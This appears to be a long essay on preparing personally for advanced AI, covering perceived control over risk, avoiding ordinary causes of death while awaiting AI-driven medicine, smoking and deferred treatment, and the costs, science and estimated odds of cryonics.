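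The added risk to the average American was very small, since 1,595 deaths in a population of about 285 million come to fewer than six micromorts per person. The risk was larger for people who switched from flying to driving. Gigerenzer reports that driving 12 miles carried about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. At that rate, driving the whole distance, about 3,000 miles, was roughly 250 times as dangerous as flying.

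The total depends on how many deaths would have happened otherwise. Estimating that from the trend between 2000 and 2001 gives 1,018 extra deaths in the first three months alone, nearly three times Gigerenzer's first figure. Fear of flying may not explain all of them. New security checks made flying slower, and deaths per mile also rose, perhaps because people under stress drove worse.

A published reply, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, raises the problem of drawing conclusions about individuals from national totals. Those totals don't show whether the people who died had given up a flight. The extra driving was concentrated on rural interstates, which is good circumstantial evidence that some of them had, but not proof.

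After bombs killed about 200 people on commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards also avoided trains for a while. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* examined travel and crash data for the following months and found no matching rise in road deaths. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism. Within the United States, driving rose more in states with more miles of highway per inhabitant. Fear did harm where people could easily switch to a more dangerous way of travelling.

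The case shows that people can flee a small danger into a larger one, but it is much weaker evidence that they do so because of how much control they feel. Writers on risk often cite it to show that people fear flying because they can't control the plane. Gigerenzer found that explanation insufficient, because car passengers also have little control and usually feel little fear.

People worried about AI would benefit from checking the dangers of any alternative they choose, such as the longer drives that come with a remote farmhouse.

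### Fatalism about tornadoes and earthquakes

John Sims and Duane Baumann looked for the opposite error, too little belief in control, in *The Tornado Threat* (1972). Tornadoes killed people at a much higher rate in the American South than in the Midwest, and Sims and Baumann doubted that the storms alone explained this. They asked a few dozen people in Alabama and Illinois to complete sentences about luck, God, their own lives and what they did when a tornado threatened. The Alabamians more often gave God or luck the deciding role. During a warning period, they tended to watch the sky, and the Illinoisans to follow the news on radio or television. Sims and Baumann suggested that fatalism in the South led people to take fewer precautions and so contributed to the deaths.

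The idea is plausible, because people who ignore a warning have less time to reach shelter. But the sample was far too small to represent two states, and the people who completed the sentences were not the people who had died. Comparing one group's beliefs with another group's death rate risks the same mistake as inferring individual motives from national traffic totals.

The states also differ in ways that have nothing to do with belief. Mobile homes, which offer poor protection from tornadoes, are more common in the South. Southern tornadoes also strike more often at night, when people are asleep and can't see them coming. Walker Ashley and colleagues' *Vulnerability Due to Nocturnal Tornadoes* (2008) found that night-time tornadoes made up about 27% of US tornadoes from 1950 to 2005 but caused about 39% of the deaths. Sims and Baumann's results are consistent with fatalism being harmful,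 but they don't provide a usable estimate of how much harm it does.

Nobody can prevent an earthquake, but builders can influence whether a house withstands it. In *Countering Fatalism* (2001), John McClure and colleagues asked people to read news reports about earthquake damage. Some reports described general destruction, while others explained that particular buildings had failed because of their design and that other buildings had survived. Readers who learned about the design differences thought the damage was more preventable. News pictures that show only collapsed buildings may therefore encourage fatalism.

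McClure's experiment measured opinions, and people who agree that a water heater should be strapped to the wall may never buy a strap. Evidence on behaviour comes mostly from health research. *Does Heightening Risk Appraisals Change People's Intentions and Behavior?* (2014), by Paschal Sheeran and colleagues, pooled experiments that had raised people's sense of risk. On average, the experiments changed behaviour a little. The effects were larger when researchers also convinced people that the recommended action worked and that they could carry it out.

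In *Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards* (2012), Michele Wood and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about disasters from a survey of American households. People who had received advice on what to do, and had seen others do it, were more likely to have prepared. A survey can't rule out that people who were already preparing paid more attention to the advice. Still, the research as a whole supports telling people what a precaution achieves over simply frightening them. That finding applies most clearly to precautions with measured effects, such as a seat belt or a bookcase bolted to the wall.

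### How much control people feel over AI

Surveys suggest that most people feel little control even over today's AI. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, drew on 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Most of the public said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and 55% wanted more control over how it is used, as did 57% of the experts. When Pew surveyed the public again in June 2025, the share wanting more control had risen to about six in ten.

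Pew's figures are poor evidence of a bias. The answers concern matters such as automated hiring and AI in customer service, and a person might feel powerless over a bank's chatbot but still think they could survive a pandemic by staying at home. The answers are also probably accurate for many respondents, who can't opt out of a bank's software.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three preregistered experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain for *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Participants who read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI became more concerned about those risks, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, participants worried more about the present harms than about the catastrophic risks. The experiments measured concern, not whether frightened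 people act or give up.

The closest large experiment on that question is about climate change. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, in *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024), tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A text designed to provoke negative emotions increased online sharing of climate information the most, by about 12%. But none of the interventions increased the amount of tedious work people did to have real trees planted, and several reduced it. If people respond similarly to AI, alarming articles may prompt more posts about AI than visits to the doctor. The comparison is loose, because planting trees contributes to solving a shared problem, while a blood-pressure check mainly benefits the person being checked.

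The main thing missing from this evidence is what people actually do. A good study would randomly assign people to read a credible warning about AI and give some of them specific, effective things to do. Months later, it would record whether they had seen a doctor, stored water, written to a legislator, stopped saving for retirement or done nothing. There are anecdotes about people who spent their savings or took on debt because they expected the world to end, but they don't show how common such reactions are.

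### Whether the argument carries over to AI

Langer could call her participants' confidence an illusion because she knew the exact odds of her lottery. Gigerenzer had crash statistics for roads and airlines. No such figures exist for the chance that a particular precaution will save someone during the transition. If a person expects a stocked cabin to help, a psychologist who studies only that person's state of mind cannot tell whether they are overestimating their control or judging it accurately.

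The argument can also be made against any choice. A critic can blame an illusion of control if someone prepares, or fatalism if they don't, so neither diagnosis is in itself a reason to act differently. The critic first has to show what preparing would achieve, and once they have, the diagnosis of bias adds little.

Fatalism is accurate when no one can influence the danger. A fatalist is right that neither stored food nor a rich person's shelter would help against extinction, and research about tornadoes doesn't change that.

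People who believe nothing would save them from extinction may wrongly apply that conclusion to ordinary illness, accidents and disasters that some people survive, where the evidence that behaviour matters is often good. Because the word "AI" covers all four outcomes, a person can easily move from "nothing would save me from extinction" to "nothing I do matters". The opposite error is just as easy to make. Someone who learns that a month's food helps in a pandemic may come to feel safer from a hostile superintelligence, although the food does nothing to protect against it.

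It is sometimes reasonable to act without knowing whether a sense of control is justified, if acting requires little sacrifice. Ignoring the money, the 40 hours of disaster preparation in the worked example are worthwhile if the preparation has better than about a 1 in 44 chance of working as assumed. The same reasoning doesn't support selling a home or abandoning a career, where a mistaken belief in control could waste years.

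### A check for any precaution

A reader can test a belief about control by naming the outcome an action is meant to affect, the mechanism, and the size of the effect. If the belief rests on a vague feeling of safety or helplessness, the reader often can't explain the mechanism.

| Belief | Outcome | Mechanism | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Giving up my motorcycle will help me live to see the new medicine" | Little change or a good transition | Fewer chances to die in a crash before it arrives | Can be estimated from miles ridden and death rates |
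| "Storing water will keep me alive" | Survivable disaster | Something safe to drink if the taps fail | Uncertain, but limited by how often people die for lack of clean water |
| "A fortified house will protect me from an AI that wants everyone dead" | Extinction | None that would stop an opponent able to defeat armies | About zero |
| "There's no point in treating my blood pressure, because AI will kill or cure us all" | Extinction or a good transition | None given for surviving until the cure, or if AI stalls | Claimed to be zero, wrongly for most outcomes |

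The size needn't be exact. At the earlier break-even rate of 2.3 micromorts an hour, and with a survivable disaster 20% likely, an hour spent storing water is worthwhile if the water would save at least one in 87,000 of the people who had it in such a disaster. If the disaster is only 2% likely, the water has to save at least one in 8,700. Most people can judge whether a precaution meets a threshold like that, even if they couldn't say whether the true figure is one in 500 or one in 5,000.

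The check may correct people's beliefs without changing what they do. Clark and Wohl cite evidence that instructions to think analytically can reduce the illusion of control. But they also describe a statistics course on the mathematics of gambling that improved students' exam results without changing how they gambled. Similarly, someone who fills in the table and finds that their blood pressure matters more than their bunker might still not make a doctor's appointment.

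## Avoiding ordinary causes of death until better medicine arrives

People who expect AI to transform medicine give much the same health advice as everyone else. Under "Stay alive", *How I'm preparing for AGI and ASI* recommends regular gym visits, healthy food and no alcohol or smoking. But these people see more to lose in dying early. A 35-year-old American can expect to live about 46 more years on average, according to *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026). If medical advances stop ageing within that time, a 35-year-old who dies next year could lose centuries of life instead of decades.

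In the earlier worked example, a good transition had a 30% chance and extinction a 10% chance, and Bostrom assumed about 1,400 years of life after a good transition. Someone who would otherwise have 50 years left then has roughly 0.30 × 1,400 + 0.60 × 50 = 450 expected years, ignoring the risk of dying before the outcome is known. Each micromort would then shorten their expected life by almost four hours instead of 26 minutes, so many precautions that weren't worth the time would become worthwhile.

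The result depends heavily on the guesses behind it. If the chance of a good transition is 1% instead of 30%, and the other 29 percentage points go to outcomes with an ordinary lifespan, the total falls from 450 years to about 59. For someone who discounts future years at 3%, the 1,400 years count as about 33, so even a 30% chance of them adds little reason to give up a risk such as riding a motorcycle.

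### Kurzweil's bridges and longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil and Grossman's *Fantastic Voyage* divides the wait for better medicine into three "bridges". The first is what people can do now, such as diet, exercise, screening and supplements. It is supposed to keep them alive until the second, biotechnology that can slow or repair much of the damage of ageing. The second is supposed to keep them alive until the third, when nanotechnology and AI can rebuild the body.

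Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per year. Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who popularised the idea in 2004, argued that the first treatments for ageing wouldn't need to cure it. If they gave a 60-year-old a few more decades, researchers could use that time to develop better ones. A person who reached escape velocity could still die in an accident, such as a car crash.

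Medicine is nowhere near that rate. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports that life expectancy at 65 rose from 19.5 years to 19.7 in a year, a fifth of the required pace. Life expectancy at birth rose by 0.6 years, but Arias and colleagues attribute 45% of that improvement to fewer deaths from accidents and 11% to fewer from Covid, neither of which has much to do with slower ageing.

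In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil nevertheless expects the most diligent people to reach escape velocity around 2030. A reader who was 60 when *Fantastic Voyage* came out is now 82, and at today's death rates more than a third of such readers would have died. There is also little evidence for the supplements in the first bridge. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to judge whether multivitamins prevent heart disease or cancer, and recommended against taking beta-carotene or vitamin E for that purpose.

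### How soon the medicine might come

The heads of AI companies have made some of the boldest recent predictions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and perhaps double the human lifespan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said on American television in April 2025 that AI might help end disease within about a decade. Their companies benefit if people believe these predictions, though both men also know a good deal about using AI in biology.

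S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024). They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States and in the places with the longest-lived populations, and found that gains in life expectancy had mostly slowed. They thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men would reach 100 unless medicine could slow ageing itself. Amodei thinks AI could make this possible, so the study doesn't refute him, but it does show that he is predicting a break with the trend.

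In *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, an April 2026 podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, the physician Emilia Javorsky argues that people repeat the promise of a cure without examining it, and that building superintelligence is not the best way to start saving lives today.

Even a very good drug has to go through trials. The trade group BIO and its partners analysed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and found that about 8% of those entering human trials won approval, after 10.5 years on average. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect an effect. The Covid vaccines support his argument, as they went from a published genome to emergency use in under a year. But vaccine researchers can count infections within months, whereas a drug's effect on ageing takes much longer to measure because people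 age slowly. TAME, a proposed trial of whether the diabetes drug metformin delays age-related disease, would follow about 3,000 people for six years. Regulators might accept a faster measure, such as a blood test of ageing, but they would first need evidence that it predicts how long people live.

Suppose AGI arrives in 2031 and the first effective treatment takes another ten years. At 2024 death rates, about 3% of today's 30-year-olds, 21% of 60-year-olds and 83% of 80-year-olds would die before the treatment arrived.

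### The chance of dying first

Arias and colleagues estimate that out of 100,000 people born, 88,595 reach 60 and 78,082 reach 70. The chance that a 60-year-old dies within ten years is therefore 1 − 78,082/88,595, or 11.9%. Anyone can repeat this calculation for a different date.

| Age now | Dies within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.7% | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| 60 | 5.0% | 11.9% | 33.4% |
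| 80 | 25.8% | 56.3% | 96.4% |

These figures hold death rates at their 2024 levels and average over healthy and sick people. They also average over men and women, whose death rates differ widely. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* gives a 30-year-old man a 0.21% chance of dying within a year and a woman of the same age 0.09%. At 80, the chances are 5.6% for men and 4.1% for women.

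A 30-year-old can't gain much, because they will probably be alive in 2036 whatever they do. The next table shows how many percentage points a person would add to their chance of surviving until the treatment arrives by cutting their death rate by a fifth throughout the wait.

| Age now | Treatment in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
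| 80 | 4.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 |

If the treatment is ten years away, the 80-year-old gains about 24 times as much as the 30-year-old. If it is 20 years away, the 60-year-old gains the most, because few 80-year-olds would live that long even with the improvement. These comparisons assume the treatment works equally well at every age, which is optimistic for people who would be 90 or 100 when it arrived. In *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, Levin expects that most people now in their 80s and 90s won't live long enough to benefit, and advises spending more time with them. Cryonics is the remaining hope for those who still want a chance.

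Cutting the death rate by a fifth is ambitious but plausible. In the SPRINT trial, published in 2015, doctors treated 9,361 people aged 50 or over who had high blood pressure and other risk factors for heart disease. Those whose doctors aimed for a systolic pressure below 120 had a 27% lower death rate than those with a target below 140. The group with the lower target also had more fainting and kidney problems. The result doesn't apply to people whose blood pressure is already low.

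### Motorcycles, cars and other common risks

NHTSA's *Motorcycles* (2026), a fact sheet from the US road-safety agency, reports the deaths per 100 million miles travelled by each type of vehicle in 2024: 28 for motorcyclists, 1.05 for people in cars and 0.63 for people in light trucks (which include most SUVs). One micromort therefore corresponds to about 3.6 miles on a motorcycle, 95 miles in a car or 159 miles in a light truck. The car and truck death rates slightly overstate the risk to each person because many of these vehicles carry more than one.

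Riding a motorcycle about 2,400 miles a year, the average for a registered motorcycle, carries a risk of roughly 670 micromorts, or about a quarter of a 35-year-old man's total annual risk of death. Ten years of such riding shortens expected life by four months for someone with 50 years left, and by three years for someone with 450 expected years left. Driving a car 12,000 miles a year carries a risk of about 126 micromorts, and living in a remote farmhouse would add 77 if it meant driving an extra 20 miles a day.

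A careful motorcyclist faces less risk than the average rider. In 2024, 26% of the riders killed were over the usual legal alcohol limit, and among all riders in fatal crashes, 35% had no valid motorcycle licence and 37% were speeding. Working out how much safer sober, licensed riders are would also require knowing how many miles they ride.

Dividing deaths by population gives the same kind of figure for other risks. The annual micromorts below use death counts from CDC's *10 Leading Causes of Death, United States, 2024* and *10 Leading Causes of Injury Deaths, United States, 2024*, and population sizes derived from the death rates in Xu and colleagues.

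| Cause | Ages 25–34 | Ages 55–64 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental poisoning, mostly drug overdoses | 300 | 370 | 120 |
| Traffic crashes | 150 | 140 | 150 |
| Suicide | 170 | 190 | 170 |
| Falls | 7 | 70 | 700 |
| Cancer | 80 | 2,370 | 7,700 |
| Heart disease | 80 | 1,840 | 9,170 |

The risk of dying in traffic barely changes with age, but the death rate from heart disease is over a hundred times as high after 65 as it is between 25 and 34. A 70-year-old who gives up night driving but leaves high blood pressure untreated is addressing the smaller risk.

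### Levin's 58% and the Singularity Survival Guide

Levin aims his advice on lifestyle risk at younger people. He recommends looking after one's mental health and avoiding motorcycles, binge drinking, hard drugs, violent partners, and driving while drunk, drowsy or distracted. In support, he claims that accidents, suicide and homicide account for about 58% of mortality risk for Americans aged 15 to 44.

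The claim was right for 2023, when accidents, suicide and homicide caused 57.8% of deaths at those ages. The counts in CDC's *10 Leading Causes of Death, United States* add up to 80,448 accidental deaths, 22,922 suicides and 16,060 homicides, and Xu and colleagues count 206,496 deaths from all causes. By 2024 the share had fallen to 54.0%, mainly because 16,586 fewer people died in accidents. Campbell's *2025 U.S. Top Causes of Death by Age Group, Preliminary* shows accidental deaths falling by another 12% to 17% across these age groups and homicides by about 14%. If other causes held steady, the share in 2025 was about 51%.

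The three causes' share of deaths also falls steeply with age. In 2024 it was 75% at ages 15 to 24, 62% at 25 to 34 and 43% at 35 to 44. By their early forties, people are more likely to die of something a doctor might have caught than of these three causes.

Levin adds that people can "dramatically" reduce their own risk, but many of his readers have less risk left to reduce than that suggests. Poisoning, mostly from drugs, caused 58% of the accidental deaths in this age range in 2024, and traffic crashes caused 32%. Someone who doesn't use drugs, drives sober and has never owned a motorcycle has already followed most of the advice, and their risk is already well below average.

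The *Singularity Survival Guide*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, makes a similar argument and ranks six dangers: car and pedestrian accidents, drug overdose, suicide, violence, infections, and finally heart disease and stroke. Its mostly sensible suggestions include choosing a car with top safety ratings, keeping the phone out of reach while driving, carrying naloxone (a drug that reverses opioid overdoses), restricting access to means of suicide, and controlling blood pressure.

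The guide describes its method as "Bayesian prioritization" of the most likely risks and most effective precautions, but it gives no probabilities to justify the order. National figures don't support that order for most adults. Traffic crashes kill more people than accidental poisoning among those aged 15 to 24, but about half as many at 25 to 34 and a third as many at 35 to 44. Heart disease, which the guide lists last, kills nearly twice as many people as traffic at 35 to 44 and almost 14 times as many at 55 to 64. Cancer isn't on the list. The order does suit a healthy 25-year-old who never uses drugs, who may be the reader the author had in mind.

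In the comments, one reader argued that loneliness should come first, citing a US Surgeon General's report that compared it to smoking. The author asked how much loneliness raises a young, healthy person's risk of death over the next ten years, and whether fixing it might take hundreds of hours. Those are also the right questions to ask about the six entries already on the list.

### Whether smoking matters less if a cure is coming

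The same hope for future medicine can also lead people to take more risks. Someone who expects AI to cure lung cancer in the 2030s might see smoking today as nearly harmless. In *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*, the Chinese writer 不懂经 (2026) repeats an unsourced story that young AI researchers in Silicon Valley have taken up smoking for this reason. The article names none of them, so this is hearsay. Despair can evidently lead to risk-taking too. The article reprints a report by the journalist Rob Price in which one person, who expects AI to kill everyone, describes exercising less and trying hard drugs.

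Levin partly accepts the argument. He thinks long-term risks such as smoking are probably less deadly for young people than current statistics suggest, but he still advises against smoking because it also harms health in the short term. His lower estimate of the risk is reasonable for someone in their early twenties, since most smoking deaths come decades later. But a cure for cancer alone wouldn't prevent most of those deaths. In the US Surgeon General's 2014 estimates, cancer accounted for only about a third of deaths from smoking, and heart and lung disease for most of the rest.

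The numbers look much worse for a 40-year-old. Prabhat Jha and colleagues found in *21st-Century Hazards of Smoking and Benefits of Cessation in the United States* (2013) that smokers died at about three times the rate of people who had never smoked and lost at least a decade of life. Quitting before 40 avoided about 90% of the excess risk. The table below applies that threefold rate to the 2024 life table, assuming for simplicity that one adult in eight smokes and that the rest die at the never-smokers' rate.

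| Cure arrives after | Non-smoker dies first | Smoker dies first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.2% | 6.5% | 4.3 points |
| 20 years | 6.6% | 18.4% | 11.8 points |
| 30 years | 15.5% | 39.7% | 24.2 points |

A 40-year-old who keeps smoking because they expect a cure in ten years adds 4.3 percentage points to their risk of dying before it arrives, compared with quitting at 40. If the cure comes 20 years late, when they are 70, the added risk is 24.2 points.

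How much life smokers lose by continuing to smoke until a cure arrives depends on what the cure does. Suppose it only repairs the damage from smoking and leaves people with an ordinary lifespan. If it arrives on time, smoking until then shortens expected life by about a year and a half, far less than the usual decade. If it arrives 20 years late, the loss is nearly seven years.

But people who expect AI to cure cancer within a decade often expect it to stop ageing too. If the treatment gives survivors 1,400 years, raising the risk of missing it by 4.3 percentage points reduces life expectancy by 60 years, six times the reduction for an ordinary smoker. A smoker's reason to quit therefore gets stronger the more they believe in the coming medicine.

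### Putting off risky or irreversible treatment

Waiting for better medicine sometimes makes sense. Levin suggests that patients told they will "never" recover should take this to mean "not for 5-20 years", and should often prioritise staying alive over riskier attempts at a cure today. He predicts that most paralysed people of middle age or younger will walk again, but gives no evidence for the timing. In *Personal AI Planning*, Kaufman writes that he is a bit more willing to live with wrist and other joint problems than he would be if he expected medicine to continue on its recent path.

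An operation that would end a patient's chronic pain might carry a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. A patient with 30 years left would normally lose 11 days of expected life by having it. With a 30% chance of living 1,400 years, as in the worked example, the expected loss is about five months. Many people would still gladly accept that loss to avoid ten years of pain, but a patient who only slightly prefers the operation to the pain might decide to wait.

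Waiting for a better treatment is safest when the condition is stable. High blood pressure and most cancers do more damage the longer they go untreated, so a patient who postpones treatment may not live to receive the better one. Even a bad knee can become dangerous if it stops someone from exercising or makes them fall, and falls killed 43,020 Americans aged 65 or over in 2024. Surgery also tends to become riskier with age, and a patient who could have had an operation at 60 may need it at 80 if the new treatment comes 20 years late.

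Waiting seems more justified when a treatment is irreversible. Fusing a painful wrist permanently ends its movement, and a later therapy that regrows cartilage might not help once the joint is gone. Medicine that can rebuild a whole joint could presumably also undo the fusion, so the patient loses out only if the new treatment can repair a damaged wrist but not a fused one. The patient can ask the surgeon whether a less drastic operation would preserve the option of later repair, and can set a date to reconsider if the new treatment hasn't arrived.

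## Cryonics and personal records as a second chance

Someone who dies before better medicine arrives can still hope that a later civilisation will bring them back. Robert Ettinger's book *The Prospect of Immortality* popularised cryonics in the 1960s as a way to keep the body or brain intact until then. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports that providers have preserved several hundred people and that thousands more have signed up. Nobody has revived any of the preserved people. A much cheaper proposal is to leave personal records detailed enough for a future AI to reconstruct the person who made them.

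### Signing up and paying

The two oldest large providers are Alcor in Arizona and the Cryonics Institute in Michigan. *Alcor vs Cryonics Institute*, an online comparison, lists these prices:

| | Alcor | Cryonics Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body | $220,000 | $28,000 to $45,000 |
| Head only | $80,000 | Not offered |
| Standby team | Included | $60,000 or more, from another company |
| Dues | $15 a year times age at joining | $120 a year, or $1,250 for life |

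A standby team waits near a dying member so that it can start cooling at once. A lifetime member of the Cryonics Institute pays at least $88,000 for preservation with standby, which is more than Alcor charges to preserve a head. The Cryonics Institute has about 2,000 members and has preserved 276 people. According to the American Biostasis Foundation, the European provider Tomorrow has more than 1,000 members, and its partner foundation stores more than 20 patients. The American Biostasis Foundation started in 2025 and is building a laboratory and storage site in the United States.

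Most customers pay through life insurance, but a fixed payout loses value as prices rise. Alcor's *50th anniversary business model* shows that preserving a whole body cost $60,000 in 1981 and $200,000 in 2022, roughly in line with inflation. A $60,000 policy bought in 1981 and never increased would now cover little more than a quarter of the price.

Signing up with Alcor takes time as well as money. *Making your cryonics arrangements official* explains that the contract is about 60 pages long and requires two witnesses who aren't relatives. Every state except California also requires a notary for the will that covers the body.

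### From legal death to storage

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues know of no country that lets a provider begin preservation before legal death. Once the heart stops, clots start to block the brain's blood vessels and its cells begin to break down. In October 2025 they surveyed 334 American physicians, and 70.7% would allow a dying patient to take an anticoagulant purely to improve preservation. For patients who have chosen an assisted death, 44.3% would let preservation begin when the patient is unconscious but the heart is still beating, and 28.8% would not.

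In conventional cryonics, the team cools the body and replaces its blood with cryoprotectants, chemicals that work like antifreeze. If enough of the solution reaches the brain, the water there vitrifies, or turns into a glass-like solid, instead of forming ice crystals that tear cells apart. The team then stores the body or head in liquid nitrogen at −196°C. Cryoprotectants also do damage by drawing water out of cells, which shrinks them.

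The alternative is to fix the brain chemically first. A fixative such as glutaraldehyde locks proteins in place and halts decay within minutes, so the cryoprotectants and cold do less harm afterwards. But fixative is toxic, and warming fixed tissue is not enough to revive it.

The American company Nectome sells this second method. In 2018 it planned to start the procedure while customers were alive and under anaesthetic, and it took deposits, including one from Sam Altman. Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome* (2018) reports that MIT then cut its ties with the company. Nectome now intends to start after legal death. Its founder writes in *Less Dead*, a 2026 announcement, that the procedure must begin within 12 minutes, so customers have to schedule it with an assisted death in Oregon. The company would store bodies at −32°C and claims that they would stay stable for centuries. A prospective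 customer commenting on the announcement put the advance price at $100,000.

The 12-minute limit comes from experiments on pigs. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports that the method worked when it began about 14 minutes after death, but that cells had visibly broken down when it began at about 18 minutes.

This excludes anyone who dies suddenly and most people with dementia. Oregon's law requires patients to be within six months of death and still able to make their own medical decisions, and people with dementia usually lose that ability earlier. Young adults would rarely benefit either, since accidents, suicide and homicide cause about half of their deaths.

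Storage depends on an organisation that keeps buying nitrogen and paying staff. R. Michael Perry of Alcor counted 17 people frozen by the end of 1973, and only one of them, James Bedford, is still frozen. Companies ran out of money, or relatives stopped paying. Alcor and the Cryonics Institute have done far better, each operating continuously for more than four decades, but a patient might need storage for much longer.

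The last step is revival. Future doctors would have to repair the brain molecule by molecule, cure whatever killed the patient and provide a working body. Or they could scan the brain's structure and run a copy of it on a computer, which neuroscientists call whole brain emulation.

### What the experiments preserved

The best evidence for preserving brain structure is a 2015 paper by Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy on aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation. They pumped glutaraldehyde and then cryoprotectant through the brains of rabbits and pigs, cooled the brains to −135°C, rewarmed them and examined samples under an electron microscope. The synapses (the connections between brain cells) were crisp, and the fibres leading to them were easy to trace.

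The Brain Preservation Foundation, a charity that offered a prize for preserving a whole brain's wiring, examined the work independently. It awarded its large-mammal prize in 2018 after inspecting the images in its *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*. The conditions were close to ideal. An earlier prize went to a rabbit brain that the team had chemically fixed while the animal was alive and stored for a single day, according to the foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images*.

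The method does not preserve electrical activity, the chemical gradients that drive it, or any ability to live again. These losses may not matter for memory. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, notes that surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and that these patients wake with their long-term memories and personality largely intact. Memories therefore don't need constant activity, but fixation may not preserve every detail they do need.

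Other researchers have tried to preserve function. IFLScience's *Can cryopreserved brains be brought back?* describes a team that vitrified whole mouse brains, rewarmed them and detected electrical activity in slices of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Roundworms have remembered what they learned before being vitrified and revived. But a roundworm has about 300 neurons and a person about 86 billion, and *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), co-written by one of the worm researchers, notes that no one else has replicated the worm result.

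Most existing patients had neither fixation nor ideal conditions. In 2026 Fahy and colleagues reported on brains vitrified without fixative in *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification*. Their only human brain came from a 73-year-old man with cancer. He had been short of oxygen for two days before he died, and the cryoprotectant went in three hours after his death. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a review of the paper, calls his case realistic. The tissue was severely shrunken, but synapses were still visible. The team examined rehydrated samples only under a light microscope, which can't show whether the fine wiring survived. The review adds that in earlier brains vitrified this way, researchers could see synapses but couldn't trace the fibres between them.

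Cryobiologists, who study living things at low temperatures, have long distanced themselves from cryonics. In its 2018 position statement, the Society for Cryobiology said that no one knows how to revive a whole mammal from cryonic storage, and it classed preserving the dead as hope or speculation, not science. Supporters agree that revival is impossible today, but argue that the brain only has to retain enough information for a later technology to use, much as a torn letter can still be legible. This argument is weakest for a badly preserved brain, because no future technology can recover information that has been lost. Nectome's founder makes the same criticism of conventional cryonics, although she also has a rival product to sell.

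### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain retains

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists about lost information. They asked respondents to imagine a laboratory animal's brain preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation without any mistakes.

| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Could someone in theory decode at least some long-term memories from it? | 41% |
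| Could someone in theory build an emulation that reproduces the animal's long-term memory behaviour? | 40% |
| The same, with recordings of the animal's brain cells as well | 62% |

Few respondents seem to have given answers near the medians. On the first question, answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median of 41% mostly reflects a split between doubters and believers. The median was 30% among specialists in how the brain stores memories and 50% among the others, though the difference could be due to chance.

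Only 12.1% of the specialists and 7.3% of the others replied, and about a quarter of those who started did not finish. The others all came from one field, computational and systems neuroscience. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts for brain preservation were more willing to reply. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which stores cryonics patients, so the survey's designers were not neutral. In the same team's 2026 survey, physicians gave a median of 25.5% for a human brain preserved within minutes and intact down to its synapses, though they presumably know less about memory than the neuroscientists do.

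The neuroscientists' median date for the first human emulation was around 2125, with a 10% chance by about 2075.

### Multiplying the odds

A common way to estimate the chance of revival is to multiply the chances of each step. With illustrative values, and assuming that humanity survives:

- a team preserves the person in time: 0.5
- the brain retains their memories: 0.4
- storage lasts until revival is possible: 0.5
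- someone attempts revival and succeeds: 0.5

The product is 0.05, or 5%. Modest changes to the assumptions move it a long way.

| Change | Chance of revival |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Memory retained: 0.75, as the believers think | 9.4% |
| Memory retained: 0.10, as the doubters think | 1.3% |
| Three more necessary steps, each 80% likely | 2.6% |
| Memory and revival tend to succeed or fail together | 8% |
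| Storage has to last 20 years instead of 100 | 8.7% |

The estimate is too high if it leaves out ways the process can fail, and several are easy to forget. Relatives may block the procedure, a coroner may order an autopsy, or dementia may have destroyed the memories before death. The 0.4 figure also comes from a question about flawless chemical fixation, which most customers don't get.

The estimate is too low if the steps depend on each other. Suppose future technology is equally likely to be superb or mediocre. If it is superb, the chance that the brain holds enough for it to work with is 0.7 and the chance of revival is 0.9. If it is mediocre, both are 0.1. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.5, but the chance that both steps succeed is 0.32 instead of 0.20, which raises the overall estimate to 8%. People also tend to avoid giving any step a probability near 1, so dividing an estimate into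 many steps can by itself make it low.

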